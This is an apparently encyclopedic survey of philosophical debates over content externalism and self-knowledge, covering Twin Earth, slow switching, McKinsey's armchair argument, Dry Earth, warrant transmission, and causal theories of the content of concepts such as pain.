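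Externalists often say that the environment determines the contents of both first-order and second-order thoughts. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, points out that this leaves open whether it determines them in the same way. The question matters on the addition view, on which Oscar has both concepts and could in principle use one in his thought and the other in his belief about it. Gibbons holds that a conscious thought causes the belief that one is having it, and that the belief inherits its content from the thought. Actions inherit content in a similar way. If Oscar wanders round the kitchen because he wants water, he is looking for water, and he doesn't have to do anything else to make water the object of his search.

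A belief about one's own thought inherits only the content of that thought. A desire for water can pass on the concept of water but not the concept of desire, which is not part of its content, so Gibbons doesn't explain knowledge of attitudes. He also admits that he can't say exactly which kinds of causation allow a belief to inherit content.

Gibbons suggests that pains influence beliefs about them in much the same way, because the felt quality of a pain helps to determine what quality the belief ascribes. If so, replacing the quality would also change the belief. But Burge's guarantee doesn't extend to pain, because the judgement that one is in pain doesn't contain a pain. If people can't be wrong about their pains, there must be some other reason.

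### Beliefs, fears and thoughts just past

Self-verifying judgements cover only what a person is thinking at that moment. Judging that one believes or fears something doesn't make it so, as with Nora's doubt about the rain. Boghossian points out that even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" doesn't verify itself, because it concerns an earlier thought that it doesn't contain. He regards our knowledge of what we have just thought as central to self-knowledge.

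On the addition view, these limits affect knowledge of content as well as knowledge of attitudes. Oscar may still hold a belief about water that he formed as a child, but ascribe to himself the corresponding belief about twater. Burge's account of self-verifying judgements doesn't rule out this mismatch, because the ascription doesn't contain the old belief. Gibbons's account does better, since a belief about a thought just past can inherit its content from that thought. But it gives up the guarantee of truth, because people can also form beliefs about their own minds in other ways, such as by applying a psychological theory to themselves.

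Kraay notes that Burge called these judgements a significant part of everyday mental activity in 1996, but in 1998 only a small part of the self-knowledge on which people have special authority. Kraay concludes that Burge's theory is consistent but explains very little. This is a fair criticism of the theory as a general account of self-knowledge. As a reply to the argument about Oscar, the theory can be much narrower, because a single case in which someone can't tell a thought from its twin would show that the inference is invalid, as long as he still knows the thought.

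### Whether this is too easy to be knowledge

Boghossian thinks Burge makes self-knowledge too easy. We usually learn a fact about the world by observing something or by inferring it from what we have observed, and Boghossian calls this kind of knowledge a cognitive achievement. Some knowledge needs no evidence, such as "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone thinks it. Boghossian argues that if knowing one's thoughts were this easy, it should not depend on how closely one attends to them, and nobody should be ignorant or mistaken about what they think. But people can choose to attend to their thoughts, adults are usually better than children at reporting them, and everyone makes mistakes.

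Kraay replies that this objection rests on reading a claim about a small class of judgements as one about all self-knowledge. Burge can agree that people are often wrong about what they fear or believe, since those judgements are not self-verifying. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't show that the judgements in that small class are knowledge, because a belief that can't be false may still be only a guess, as Nora's was about the trace element.

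The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* describes several ways to fill this gap. Burge says that people have an entitlement to these judgements, a kind of justification that doesn't require them to produce evidence. He argues that people who reason critically have to assess their own thoughts as reasons, which would make no sense if they didn't know what those thoughts were. Christopher Peacocke asks whether we can instead use the judgements in critical reasoning only because we are already entitled to them. This is a good question, because needing self-knowledge for critical reasoning doesn't give us that knowledge.

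Sanford Goldberg and T. Parent suggest that a self-verifying judgement counts as knowledge when the person also realises that it verifies itself. This would distinguish Oscar from Nora, who knew no biology and so did not realise that her guess was bound to be true. But few people have ever considered whether their judgements verify themselves, and it would be strange if only they knew what they were thinking. Gibbons instead holds that the belief counts as knowledge because a reliable process produces it. His answer covers ordinary people, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it.

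### The memory argument

Boghossian has another reason to deny that self-verifying judgements are knowledge. Suppose that on a certain day on Earth Oscar thinks that water is wet, and judges that he is thinking it. Years later, on Twin Earth, he thinks back to that day. Peter Ludlow set out the argument in premises, which for Oscar become:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows on Twin Earth whatever he knew on that day.
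2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. On Twin Earth, he doesn't know that he thought on that day that water is wet.
4. So he didn't know it on that day either.

Boghossian regards the first premise as a platitude about memory. He thinks we can stipulate the second, because it would be odd if thoughts with wide content were easy to know but difficult to remember. Burge himself gives some support to the third, since he allows that a traveller who learned about the switches might not know whether he had been thinking about water or twater the day before.

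On the replacement view, the first two premises can't both be true. Oscar no longer has the concept of water, so he can't think, let alone remember, that he once thought that water is wet. If losing a concept like this counts as forgetting, as Anthony Brueckner suggests, the second premise is false. If it doesn't, people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, and the first premise is false. Kraay prefers the second description and compares the switch to a botched brain operation, after which we wouldn't say that the patient had merely forgotten most of her life. On either description, his later loss of knowledge gives us no reason to think that Oscar didn't know his thought at the time.

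Brueckner also objects to the first premise on grounds that don't depend on losing a concept. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters a district full of fake barn fronts, even if she is still right and remembers everything. The switch might deprive Oscar of knowledge in a similar way.

Ludlow himself replies that the contents of memories change with the environment. When Oscar recalls that day, he seems to remember thinking that twater is wet. Others objected that this memory would be false, since he had never come across twater at the time. Ludlow answered that it could still be useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will believe on Twin Earth that people can drown in twater, which is just as dangerous. But that is a belief about a liquid, whereas the argument concerns Oscar's knowledge of a past thought. Kraay grants that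 Ludlow's later position defeats the first premise, but says it also makes such memories impossible.

On the addition view, the third premise is false, so this problem does not arise. Burge said in 1998 that he had always assumed the traveller keeps his old concepts, and that memory normally preserves the content of the earlier thought through a causal connection with it. Gibbons finds it easy to see how contact with a new liquid could give someone a concept, but not how it could take one away.

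He supports the view with an example. Suppose you have two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, who look alike. You have never seen them together and think they are one person. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember one Vinnie dancing at a wedding and say "Vinnie sure can dance". Later, with your father's relatives, you remember the other Vinnie dancing at a party and say the same thing. You seem to have referred to a different cousin each time, although you couldn't have told the two thoughts apart. Oscar's word "water" might similarly express one concept when he talks about his childhood and another when he orders a drink.

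This doesn't guarantee that Oscar is right about all his past thoughts. Suppose he was still on Earth last year, and now he sees some twater with a purplish glint and says "I was wrong last year to think that water never has a purplish glint". If he is drawing on a stored memory of his earlier belief, he is right about what he believed. If he has unconsciously inferred what he believed by assuming that last year's liquid was the same as this one, he credits himself with a belief about twater that he never had. Gibbons attributes this mistake to the inference, not memory.

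According to Gibbons, when Oscar learns of the switch, he forms two new concepts, one for each liquid, and stops treating what he knows about one as evidence about the other. Since neither concept has the same functional role as his old one, Gibbons concludes that Oscar can no longer think his old thoughts, and that the answer to "did you think about water or twater?" is "neither". This seems too drastic, since learning that you have two cousins called Vinnie would surely not stop you from remembering what you thought at the wedding.

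### Knowing a thought and comparing it with another

In 1994, Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens drew a distinction that explains how Oscar can remember his old thought without being able to say whether it was the same as the one he is having now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing the content of a thought is different from having comparative knowledge of content, which is knowing whether two thoughts have the same content. Oscar may know that he once thought that water is wet, and that he is now thinking that twater is wet, without knowing that these are different thoughts. In the same way, someone can know that one glass contains water and another contains H2O without knowing that they contain the same stuff.

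Most externalists agree that Oscar lacks comparative knowledge. Falvey and Owens argue that we can't plausibly expect introspection to provide this knowledge, whether or not externalism is true.

In an example of Ludlow's, Oscar has moved from Earth to Twin Earth, where he falls into some XYZ and thinks, "I am thinking that water is wet, and I thought that water is wet years ago, so I have thought that water is wet at least twice." If memory preserves content, one premise is about a thought of twater and the other is about a thought of water, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Kraay compares Oscar to someone who sees Venus in the morning and again in the evening, calls it by a different name each time, and concludes that he has seen two stars. But that person could check his reasoning and notice that he had assumed the two names stand for different things. Oscar has only one word and no reason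 to suspect that it expresses two concepts. An externalist who accepts the addition view, on which Oscar gains a new concept and keeps the old one, therefore has to accept that a careful thinker can reason invalidly and be unable to discover it by reflection.

Brueckner challenges the distinction itself with a principle about inference. If Oscar knows that this very thought is the thought that twater is wet, he should be able to infer that it is not the thought that water is wet. He can't know this conclusion without investigating his surroundings, so it seems that he doesn't know the premise. On the replacement view, Oscar can't formulate the conclusion, because he has no concept of water. On the addition view, he may have both concepts, so the objection is stronger. Whether it succeeds depends on what it takes to rule out a relevant alternative.

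### Relevant alternatives

For most people, having been switched is not a relevant alternative, just as forgery is not a relevant alternative in a town without forgers. Ted Warfield therefore concludes that Boghossian's argument does not threaten their self-knowledge. At most it shows that an externalist can describe circumstances in which people would lack it. Ludlow replies that undetected switches are common. An American who moves to Britain may gradually begin to use "chicory" for a different leaf, and "pragmatism" stands for somewhat different doctrines in different philosophical circles. Warfield answers that even if such switches are common, they don't make externalism incompatible with self-knowledge, since there could be a world without them. That is correct, but it leaves open whether people in this world know their thoughts. A better answer to Ludlow is that many of his examples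 involve brief moves between groups, and externalists generally deny that a quick switch changes content.

Relying on the rarity of switches also gives up the ability Descartes thought he had to know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else. Gibbons therefore argues that Oscar knows his thoughts even when the alternative is relevant. His example is a birdwatcher looking at a real duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are lifelike, she would have taken one for a duck, so she is right only by luck. If they are crude, she would have recognised a decoy, so she knows that she is looking at a duck, even if she never considers the possibility of decoys. Her knowledge depends on whether she would have made a mistake and does not require her to have gone through any reasoning.

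Oscar would not have made a mistake, because if he had been thinking that water is wet, he would have believed that he was thinking that water is wet, and not that twater is. Falvey and Owens had already used a similar point against Boghossian's argument. The comparison with crude decoys is imperfect, because the birdwatcher avoids mistakes by telling ducks from decoys, whereas Oscar can't tell his two thoughts apart. This difference helps to explain what is wrong with the argument's fourth step. Oscar avoids mistakes without noticing any difference, because his belief about his thought changes whenever the thought does. It is natural to assume that knowledge always requires noticing differences, because that is how people normally avoid mistakes about coins and ducks.

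In *Externalism and Self-Knowledge: Content, Use, and Expression*, Bar-On offers another model of how someone can know something without having to rule out a lookalike. A woman who can feel that she is sitting down doesn't have to check that it isn't her identical twin who is sitting. She didn't work out who was sitting by recognising herself, so she couldn't have confused herself with her sister. Bar-On thinks people know the contents of their thoughts in a similar way.

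Goldberg has a version of the argument that uses no premises about memory. Suppose that Oscar learns about the switches but not when they happened. He says "I am thinking that water is wet", realises that this could describe either of two thoughts, and can't tell which. Goldberg's principle is that someone in this position doesn't know the content of what he has said. Brueckner replies that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge. Parent's view helps to explain why both descriptions are tempting. Whether we say that someone knows *what* he is thinking depends on why we are asking. Oscar's self-verifying judgement is a good answer if we are asking whether he can be certain of anything at all, but not if we are asking which of the two thoughts he is having.

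Gary Ebbs argues that a sceptic can't apply the argument to himself without undermining it. The sceptic's premise is that if he is on Earth, his sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet. He also says that he doesn't know which thought the sentence expresses. But he used the same words to state his premise, so he doesn't know what the premise means and can hardly be justified in accepting it. Brueckner responds that the premise seems true whichever liquid "water" refers to. Ebbs then describes odd worlds in which it would be false, for instance because "Earth" refers to a planet other than the speaker's own. The exchange suggests that doubts about the meaning of one's own words easily spread to the words used to state those doubts, but it doesn't explain how Oscar knows his thoughts.

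Oscar, then, can know what thought he is having without being able to tell it from its twin. His judgement about it is true, and not by luck. But if someone tells him about the two planets, teaches him the words "water" and "twater", and asks which word fits his thought, he will have to find out where he has been living and what is in the lakes there to answer.

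## Whether knowing one's thoughts reveals the environment

Suppose that Oscar has never left Earth and does know that he is thinking that water is wet, perhaps because his judgement verifies itself. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that if externalism is true, this knowledge would let Oscar find out too much. The argument goes like this:

1. Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
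2. He can also know from the armchair that anyone who is thinking that water is wet must be in a certain kind of environment.
3. So he can deduce, still from the armchair, that he is in that kind of environment.
4. But nobody can know from the armchair what kind of environment he is in.

"From the armchair" means without empirical investigation of the world. Philosophers usually write "a priori", which in this debate covers introspection. Step 1 is the ordinary view of self-knowledge. Step 2, which we can call the linking premise, seems to come from externalism, because externalists defend their view with thought experiments rather than laboratory experiments. If the required environment contains water, Oscar could establish that water exists by noticing what he is thinking and doing some philosophy. That seems absurd, so McKinsey concludes that we can't accept both externalism and armchair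 self-knowledge.

The argument is only that Oscar, once he knows his thought, could go on to deduce something about his environment. It doesn't assume that he must know about his environment first. McKinsey agrees with Burge that he needn't, since nobody learns all the infinitely many consequences of a thing before knowing it. The argument also doesn't depend on a traveller or on a pair of thoughts that Oscar can't tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Byrne, that the argument specifically threatens peculiar access. Even if Oscar had to learn his thoughts from evidence, he might still have more evidence than anyone else.

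### What a thought about water requires

Burge compares the dependence of thoughts on the environment with other kinds of dependence that people can't discover from the armchair. McKinsey illustrates the idea with Oscar's mother. Oscar could not have existed without her, and he can know from the armchair that he exists. But he can't deduce from this that she existed, because he can't know from the armchair that his existence depends on hers. If his thought depends on water in the same way, the linking premise is true, but Oscar needs evidence to know it.

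McKinsey replies that this sort of dependence is too common to be what externalists mean. All of Oscar's mental states depend on his mother, so all of them would count as wide, and externalism would be trivial. McKinsey thinks externalists must say that the existence of something outside Oscar follows from his having the thought, by steps he could know without investigating the world. The threat of triviality shows that externalists need more than dependence on a mother, but not that they need a connection Oscar could know in this way. Anthony Brueckner suggests that a thought about water may depend on something specific to its content, such as the existence of water, even if only investigation could reveal the dependence.

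The required environment is also unclear. Putnam's case suggests that contact with H2O is enough to give Oscar the concept of water and that contact with XYZ is not. It doesn't show that contact with H2O is the only way to get the concept. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* therefore advises externalists to reject the linking premise, arguing that neither externalism nor the Twin Earth cases support the claim that having the concept requires contact with water. Putnam's elm example suggests that a person could also acquire the concept from other people.

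Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, weakens the conclusion to allow for people who borrow the concept from others. Oscar could know from the armchair that either water exists or other speakers with the concept of water exist. Jessica Brown had proposed a similar condition in 1995. Noordhof (2004), in *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?*, says that on Brown's condition, either Oscar's environment contains water and his concept is a natural kind concept, or he belongs to a community that has the concept. Externalists will find this harder to deny, because it combines the two ways they usually say people acquire such concepts. But Oscar still shouldn't be able to know it from the armchair, because it rules out his being alone in a world without water.

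In a note to *Other Bodies*, Burge also suggests that a person might acquire a concept like that of water by theorising, since scientists sometimes anticipate a chemical kind before anybody finds it in nature. A solitary chemist in a world without water might work out that two hydrogen atoms could combine with one oxygen atom, and wonder what the resulting liquid would be like. If she has the concept of water, having it requires neither water nor a community. But her concept may not be quite the same as Oscar's, since he doesn't think of water as H2O.

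But Oscar isn't a chemist, and presumably he can know that without empirical investigation. Burge finds it "incredible" that someone so ignorant of chemistry could have thoughts about water if neither water nor other speakers existed, because nothing in his own mind would make his word mean water and not twater. So the argument can avoid the chemist counterexample if we restrict the linking premise to people with no theory of what water is made of. Brown's more general restriction covers people who are unsure whether a concept applies to something when there is a definite fact about whether it does.

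Noordhof doubts that anyone can know from the armchair that she is in the position Brown describes. She would have to know that there is a definite answer in the cases that puzzle her, and she may have to learn this from how other people use the word. Her concept might also be vague, which is different from having no concept. Noordhof also cites Kevin Falvey's point that people can make up concepts, such as "gliver" for anything that is gold or silver. Someone who had forgotten making up a concept might be unsure how to apply it, even though no community had ever used it. This example seems less damaging than the doubt about definite answers, because whoever made up "gliver" first needed the concepts of gold and silver, and McKinsey's argument could start again from those.

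### Dry Earth

The linking premise also depends on whether a word like "water" can express a concept when it refers to nothing. On Boghossian's Dry Earth, people seem to see and drink a clear liquid that they call "water", but the liquid is a shared mirage. Internally, these people are just like people on Earth. If their word expresses a concept, then "water" can play the same role in someone's mind whether or not there is any water. Oscar would then have to investigate his surroundings to find out whether his own concept requires water, so he couldn't know the linking premise from the armchair.

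Boghossian argues that externalists can't say that the word expresses a concept:

1. Any concept it expressed would be either compound, meaning built out of other concepts, or atomic.
2. It can't be compound. Putnam's case works only if "water" expresses an atomic concept on Earth, and people who are alike inside can't have concepts that differ in internal structure.
3. It can't be atomic. With no liquid causing people to use the word, nothing settles what it would apply to. So nothing settles what would make "water is wet" true, and externalists hold that the content of a thought fixes what would make it true.
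4. So on Dry Earth "water" expresses no concept.

Oscar can know from the armchair that his word "water" does express a concept, so he could deduce that he isn't on Dry Earth.

Boghossian admits that the compound answer is the natural one. The people of Dry Earth seem to mean something like "the clear, tasteless liquid in our rivers and taps", and to be wrong that there is any. Some externalists accept that answer and deny that a difference in a concept's structure requires a difference inside the thinker. Peter Ludlow has tried this, though he concedes it is uncomfortable. Others look for an account of empty concepts that fits externalism. Gabriel Segal objects that if the concept of a unicorn is empty in every possible world, then unicorns are impossible, like round squares. If it is empty only by accident, he argues, its content must come from a description such as "horse with a horn",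 and that content would be the same in any environment. Besson, in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, also argues that externalists cannot give empty kind words a meaning.

The history of science includes smaller versions of Dry Earth. Physicists once used "luminiferous ether" for a medium that was supposed to fill empty space and carry light, and they abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887. Nuccetelli holds in *Knowing that One Knows What One Is Talking About* that these physicists had thoughts whose contents depended only on what was inside the physicists themselves. We have to investigate a word's causal history to find out whether it is like "water" or like "ether". If so, Oscar can't know the linking premise from the armchair, even though it is true of his word.

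It is very hard to believe that a generation of physicists had no thoughts when they wrote about the ether, so there is probably a mistake in Boghossian's dilemma. But the example doesn't show where the mistake is, because the physicists had a theory of the ether that could have supplied a description, whereas Oscar has no theory of water. Brie Gertler has also argued that this response to the dilemma deprives externalists of the self-knowledge they want to protect. If Oscar can't tell from the armchair whether he has the concept of water or its Dry Earth counterpart, perhaps he can't know from the armchair that he is thinking about water. But her argument relies on the same assumption as the slow-switching argument.

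### Reasons that don't carry over

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright reply that even if Oscar can know the linking premise from the armchair, the deduction could not teach him anything. In *Closure and Transmission Again*, Wright (2022) gives the example of seeing that a town hall clock says 10.51 and concluding that it is 10.51. He then reasons that since the clock says 10.51 and it is 10.51, the clock must be accurate on this occasion. The reasoning is valid, and he may have good grounds for thinking that it is 10.51. But it would be idiotic to feel reassured about the clock, because he had to trust it to get those grounds.

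Wright (2003), in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, calls this a failure of transmission. A warrant is whatever entitles someone to believe something. Warrant transmits across a valid argument if having it for the premises and seeing that the argument is valid can give someone a warrant for the conclusion that she didn't have before. Closure is a weaker principle, on which anyone with a warrant for the premises also has one for the conclusion, whatever its source. The clock case satisfies closure, since anyone entitled to believe the clock's reading is also entitled to think the clock accurate. Wright's test for transmission is whether someone could accept the grounds for the premises while keeping an open mind about the conclusion. The clock case fails this test, because nobody with an open mind about whether the clock was accurate could accept its reading as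 evidence of the time.

Self-knowledge doesn't seem to rest on evidence in this way, so Wright also discusses direct perception, using an example of Dretske's. A visitor to a zoo sees some zebras and believes that they are zebras. If they are zebras, then they aren't cleverly painted mules. But she has only taken a quick look and hasn't checked for painted mules, so what she sees gives her no new reason to think that there aren't any, which she was already taking for granted.

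Wright thinks that Oscar is in the same position. Someone on Dry Earth who says "I believe that water is wet" seems to himself to be expressing a belief, but if Boghossian is right, there is no such belief for him to express. Oscar's ordinary self-knowledge doesn't check for this illusion, just as the visitor's glance doesn't check for paint. Davies reaches a similar result by asking what Oscar could doubt. If Oscar accepts the linking premise and doubts whether there is any water, he must also doubt whether there is such a thing as the thought that water is wet. So he can't use his knowledge of that thought to settle the doubt. (In Wright (2000), *Replies*, this is a "worst-case" diagnosis, because Wright isn't sure that anyone can know the linking premise without investigation.)

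An advantage of this diagnosis is that it applies to other arguments. *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge* describes the same difficulty in one argument about the architecture of the mind and another about colour concepts. But Boghossian says he would be surprised if any example of knowing an argument's premises, but not its conclusion, from the armchair survived scrutiny. The clock and zebra cases aren't such examples, since people learn about both by looking, but they do seem to show that a valid argument can fail to transmit warrant.

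Brown, Brueckner and Sarah Sawyer have all raised a more serious objection: the reply misidentifies what was absurd. Suppose Oscar has to be entitled to assume that there is water before he can claim to know his thought. If that entitlement comes from experience, his self-knowledge depends on empirical evidence, and McKinsey was right. If it doesn't, Oscar has a non-empirical warrant for believing that water exists, which was the absurd result, and it hardly matters that he had the warrant before he made the deduction. Pritchard, in *McKinsey paradoxes, radical scepticism, and the transmission of knowledge across known entailments*, also argues that Davies and Wright fail to meet McKinsey's challenge.

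Davies can decline to say whether Oscar has a warrant from the armchair, since the deduction would fail to transmit one either way, but this leaves the question about the entitlement unanswered. Wright answers that people may take the existence of water for granted unless they have reason to doubt it, much as they may take it for granted that their senses aren't deceiving them. This is plausible, because assuming without checking that there is water is different from finding it out by reflection. But then Wright's answer depends mostly on the entitlement, and the failure of transmission explains only why Oscar can't improve on it. Wright still has to show that something Oscar merely takes for granted can support knowledge of his thoughts and not just reasonable confidence about them.

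### Accepting the conclusion, or giving up the armchair

Sawyer thinks Oscar's armchair warrant can transmit to the conclusion, giving him some reason to believe that the environment is as his thought requires. She doesn't claim that this refutes scepticism about the external world, because the warrant is weak and further evidence could defeat it. Grundmann similarly accepts that introspection can give people knowledge that has implications for the world outside them.

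Noordhof tries to make it less strange that Oscar could reach a conclusion as specific as "Water exists" from the armchair. He argues that Oscar needs only the ability to recognise that whatever his thought requires is there, not a method of detecting H2O. Had Oscar grown up with XYZ, the same reasoning would have led him to a true conclusion about twater, which he would have put in the same words. This helps with Twin Earth but much less with Dry Earth, where someone would seem to himself to go through the same reasoning and would end up just as confident. Oscar's deduction would therefore not reassure anybody seriously worried about being on Dry Earth, which suggests that Davies and Wright are right about transmission even if their reply is incomplete.

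The opposite response is to accept that the conclusion is absurd and give up step 1. Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their own minds by observing their behaviour, and Peter Carruthers has argued more recently that they interpret themselves much as they interpret others, though with additional sensory information. Bill Brewer's reason has more to do with externalism, since he suggests that to have the concept of water, a person must be able to pick out samples of it by perception. Anyone who can think about water would then already know from experience that it exists, so the conclusion of McKinsey's deduction would be something Oscar had to know before he could start it.

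But even if a person needs experience to acquire a concept, not everything they know by using it is empirical. In Noordhof's example, someone may have to see blue things to get the concept of blue, but can then know without looking that blue is a colour. Brewer would have to show that Oscar's knowledge of his thought still rests on his past encounters with water, and not merely that he couldn't have had the thought without them.

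Stephen Schiffer's example of toothache suggests a smaller concession. Nora feels a toothache, and if she has a toothache then teeth exist, but surely she can't learn from the armchair that teeth exist. Boghossian answers that she knows by introspection only that she has a certain kind of pain, not that it is in a tooth. A person with no teeth could feel the same thing. An externalist could say something similar about Oscar. Mark Rowlands proposes that Oscar knows from the armchair only that if the environment is as it should be, he is thinking that water is wet. This is much less than people usually think they know about their thoughts. The proposal is also unstable, because the conditional contains the concept of water. If Oscar can know from the armchair that he is considering the conditional, he can run McKinsey's argument again.

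Each position therefore has a different claim to defend:

| Position | What it rejects | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey and Boghossian | Externalism together with armchair self-knowledge | That externalists can know the linking premise from the armchair, and that warrant transmits to the conclusion |
| Burge, Brueckner and Nuccetelli | Armchair knowledge of the linking premise | That Oscar could have his thought without the stated environment, or that only investigation shows he needs it |
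| Davies and Wright | Transmission of warrant | That Oscar can know his thoughts while taking the environment for granted |
| Sawyer | The absurdity of the conclusion | That a weak armchair warrant for believing in water is harmless |
| Ryle, Carruthers and Brewer | Armchair self-knowledge | That people's knowledge of their own thoughts rests on experience |

McKinsey and Boghossian don't have to defend step 1, because the externalists they are arguing against accept it. They depend most on the linking premise, which is easy to reject if the required environment is one that contains water. Externalists should worry about the version on which someone ignorant of chemistry needs either water or other speakers, because it is much harder to reject.

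The argument would be much less troubling if what a thought required were a mental state. Suppose that nobody could have the concept of pain without having been in pain. Nora could then deduce that she has been in pain from the fact that she is thinking about pain. It wouldn't be absurd for her to know this from the armchair, since she can remember her burnt hand without investigating anything. But the result would be absurd if people can borrow concepts of experience from others, as Ball and Tye believe. Mary, in her black-and-white room, could then deduce only that either she or somebody else has had the experience of red. Since she knows that she hasn't, she could work out from the armchair that other people exist.

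## How self-knowledge compares with perception under causal theories of content

Most replies to McKinsey assume that Oscar knows his thoughts very differently from how he knows about water. A causal theory of content makes this less obvious. If Oscar's concept of water is about water because water has the right causal relation to his use of the concept, then Nora's concept of pain may be about pain for a similar reason. Her judgement that she is in pain might then be much like his judgement that there is water in the glass.

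### When an itch triggers the concept of pain

Let PAIN stand for Nora's concept of pain. On the simplest causal theory, PAIN is about pains because pains cause her to apply it. But suppose itches sometimes cause her to apply it too. She feels a sharp prickling in her foot, judges that she is in pain, and then realises that it is only an itch. Her judgement seems mistaken. But if a concept is about whatever causes its use, PAIN is about pains-or-itches, and her judgement was true.

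Causal theories of content face the disjunction problem. Whenever something causes us to misapply a concept, we could count it among the things the concept is about, and the application would then be correct. The problem also arises for the concept BELIEF. Nora sometimes judges that she believes something when she only hopes it, and unless we can exclude hopes from the relevant causes, BELIEF is about beliefs-or-hopes.

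(If Kripke is right that whatever feels like pain is pain, the prickling can't have felt exactly like a pain. We have to suppose that Nora judged too quickly.)

Some unusual causes of a thought don't involve any error. When a dentist asks "does it hurt?", the patient thinks of pain even if nothing hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, in which a question makes someone think of a dog without giving him a false belief. A causal theory still has to explain why the concept PAIN isn't partly about dentists' questions.

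Jerry Fodor's solution is that some causal connections depend on others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his theory, a concept is about Xs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause uses of the concept.
2. If anything else actually causes uses of the concept, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and doesn't consist in one connection having come before the other.

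Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. Nora applies PAIN to an itch only when she takes it for a pain, so if pains stopped triggering PAIN, itches would stop triggering it too. But if she learned to recognise prickling, itches would stop triggering PAIN while pains still did. PAIN is therefore about pains, and she is wrong when she applies it to an itch. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but we don't want to say that the dog's salivation means food.

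Adams and Aizawa point out that electrodes in the brain could probably trigger any concept directly. If an electrode could trigger PAIN whether or not pains did, the theory's second condition would fail. It is also hard to explain why itches trigger PAIN only because pains do without saying that Nora mistakes the itches for pains, which assumes that PAIN is already about pain. The fact that the itches resemble pains in being sharp doesn't explain why the dependence goes only one way, because pains resemble those itches just as much.

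Another objection matters more for Twin Earth. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. At that time, anything that stopped one mineral from triggering the concept would have stopped the other too, so neither connection was more basic. The same would be true of H2O and XYZ for someone who encountered both. A Twin Earth case about pain would need another state that triggers PAIN just as pain does. If a person had both states, Fodor's conditions would not single out either. Twins who each had only one of the states would avoid this problem, because the second condition covers only things that actually trigger the concept.

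### Ninety-eight pains and two itches

Finding what most often triggers Nora's concept PAIN isn't enough to tell us whether she is making mistakes or the concept has changed its object. Suppose she judges "I am in pain" 100 times, and that pains trigger 98 of these judgements and itches trigger two. If a concept is about whatever triggers the most uses of it, then PAIN is about pains-or-itches, which trigger all 100, and the two judgements triggered by itches are not mistakes.

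Roche and Sober show in *Disjunction and Distality* that this difficulty affects any theory on which a judgement is about whatever is most probable given that someone makes it. A theory can avoid it by using the reverse probability, that is, how likely Nora is to make the judgement given that she has a pain. Robert Rupert's theory does this for concepts of natural kinds. On his view, such a concept is about the kind whose members trigger it in the highest proportion of encounters. If we extend this to PAIN, we need to know how many pains and itches Nora has had, including those that didn't trigger the concept.

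The table gives a first period and two different ways in which the figures might later be reversed.

| Period (all figures invented) | Pains that trigger PAIN | Itches that trigger PAIN | Share of the 100 uses that pains trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 98 of 100 | 2 of 200 | 98% |
| Later, if Nora develops a skin complaint | 2 of 2 | 98 of 9,800 | 2% |
| Later, if something changes in her brain | 2 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 2% |

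Itches trigger 98 of the 100 uses of PAIN in both of the later periods. With the skin complaint, however, Nora still mistakes only about one itch in every hundred for a pain. She makes more mistakes than before only because she itches all day and is hardly ever in pain. PAIN is still about pains, so 98 of her 100 judgements are wrong.

If her brain changes so that almost every itch triggers PAIN and almost no pain does, we would probably say at first that she was making mistakes, just as Oscar is mistaken about his first glass of XYZ. Rupert's theory supports this, because it counts her whole history. Over the periods before and after the change, 100 of her 200 pains (50%) and 100 of her 300 itches (33%) have triggered PAIN, so the concept is still about pains. After another period like the last one, the totals are 102 of 300 pains (34%) and 198 of 400 itches (49.5%), so PAIN is now about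 itches and most of her recent judgements are true.

On Fodor's theory, what PAIN refers to doesn't depend on how often itches trigger it. If itches would stop triggering PAIN once pains did, Nora is making mistakes, however many there are. If itches now trigger it independently of pains, PAIN has come to refer to itches, or at least to both. The change could therefore happen overnight. On Rupert's theory the change is gradual, which fits better with what externalists say about Oscar, who goes on thinking about water for some time after his move.

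Neither theory makes this a Twin Earth case. If Nora now scratches whenever she judges that she is "in pain", her concept has a new functional role as well as a new object.

It can also be unclear which link in the causal chain a concept is about. A burn causes a pain, the pain sends a signal to whatever forms Nora's judgements, and the signal triggers PAIN. The signal is closer to the judgement and predicts it better than the pain does, so a theory on which a concept is about its most efficient trigger may imply that PAIN is about the signal. Perception raises the same problem, because a dog causes a pattern on the retina before it causes a thought of a dog. For perceptual beliefs, Roche and Sober consider eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can handle disjunctions and some can pick out the right link in the chain, but none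 can do both. Counting triggers is therefore not enough to settle what DOG or PAIN is about.

### How a thought can justify a belief about it

If some causal theory can solve these problems, the next question is whether a causal link can give people knowledge of their own minds as it gives them knowledge of their surroundings. Gibbons thinks it can. He starts by noting that a person may have a good reason to believe something but believe it for another reason. He suggests that something is her reason for believing partly because it causes the belief. So Nora's pain helps to justify her belief that she is in pain only if it helps to cause that belief. If she is guessing, the pain plays no part in justifying her belief, even though the belief is true.

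Gibbons holds that a thought justifies the second-order belief it causes more like the way an experience justifies a belief about that experience than the way a premise supports a conclusion. A premise can justify Nora's conclusion only if she believes the premise, but her fear that it will rain can justify her belief that she has this fear whether or not she believes that it will rain.

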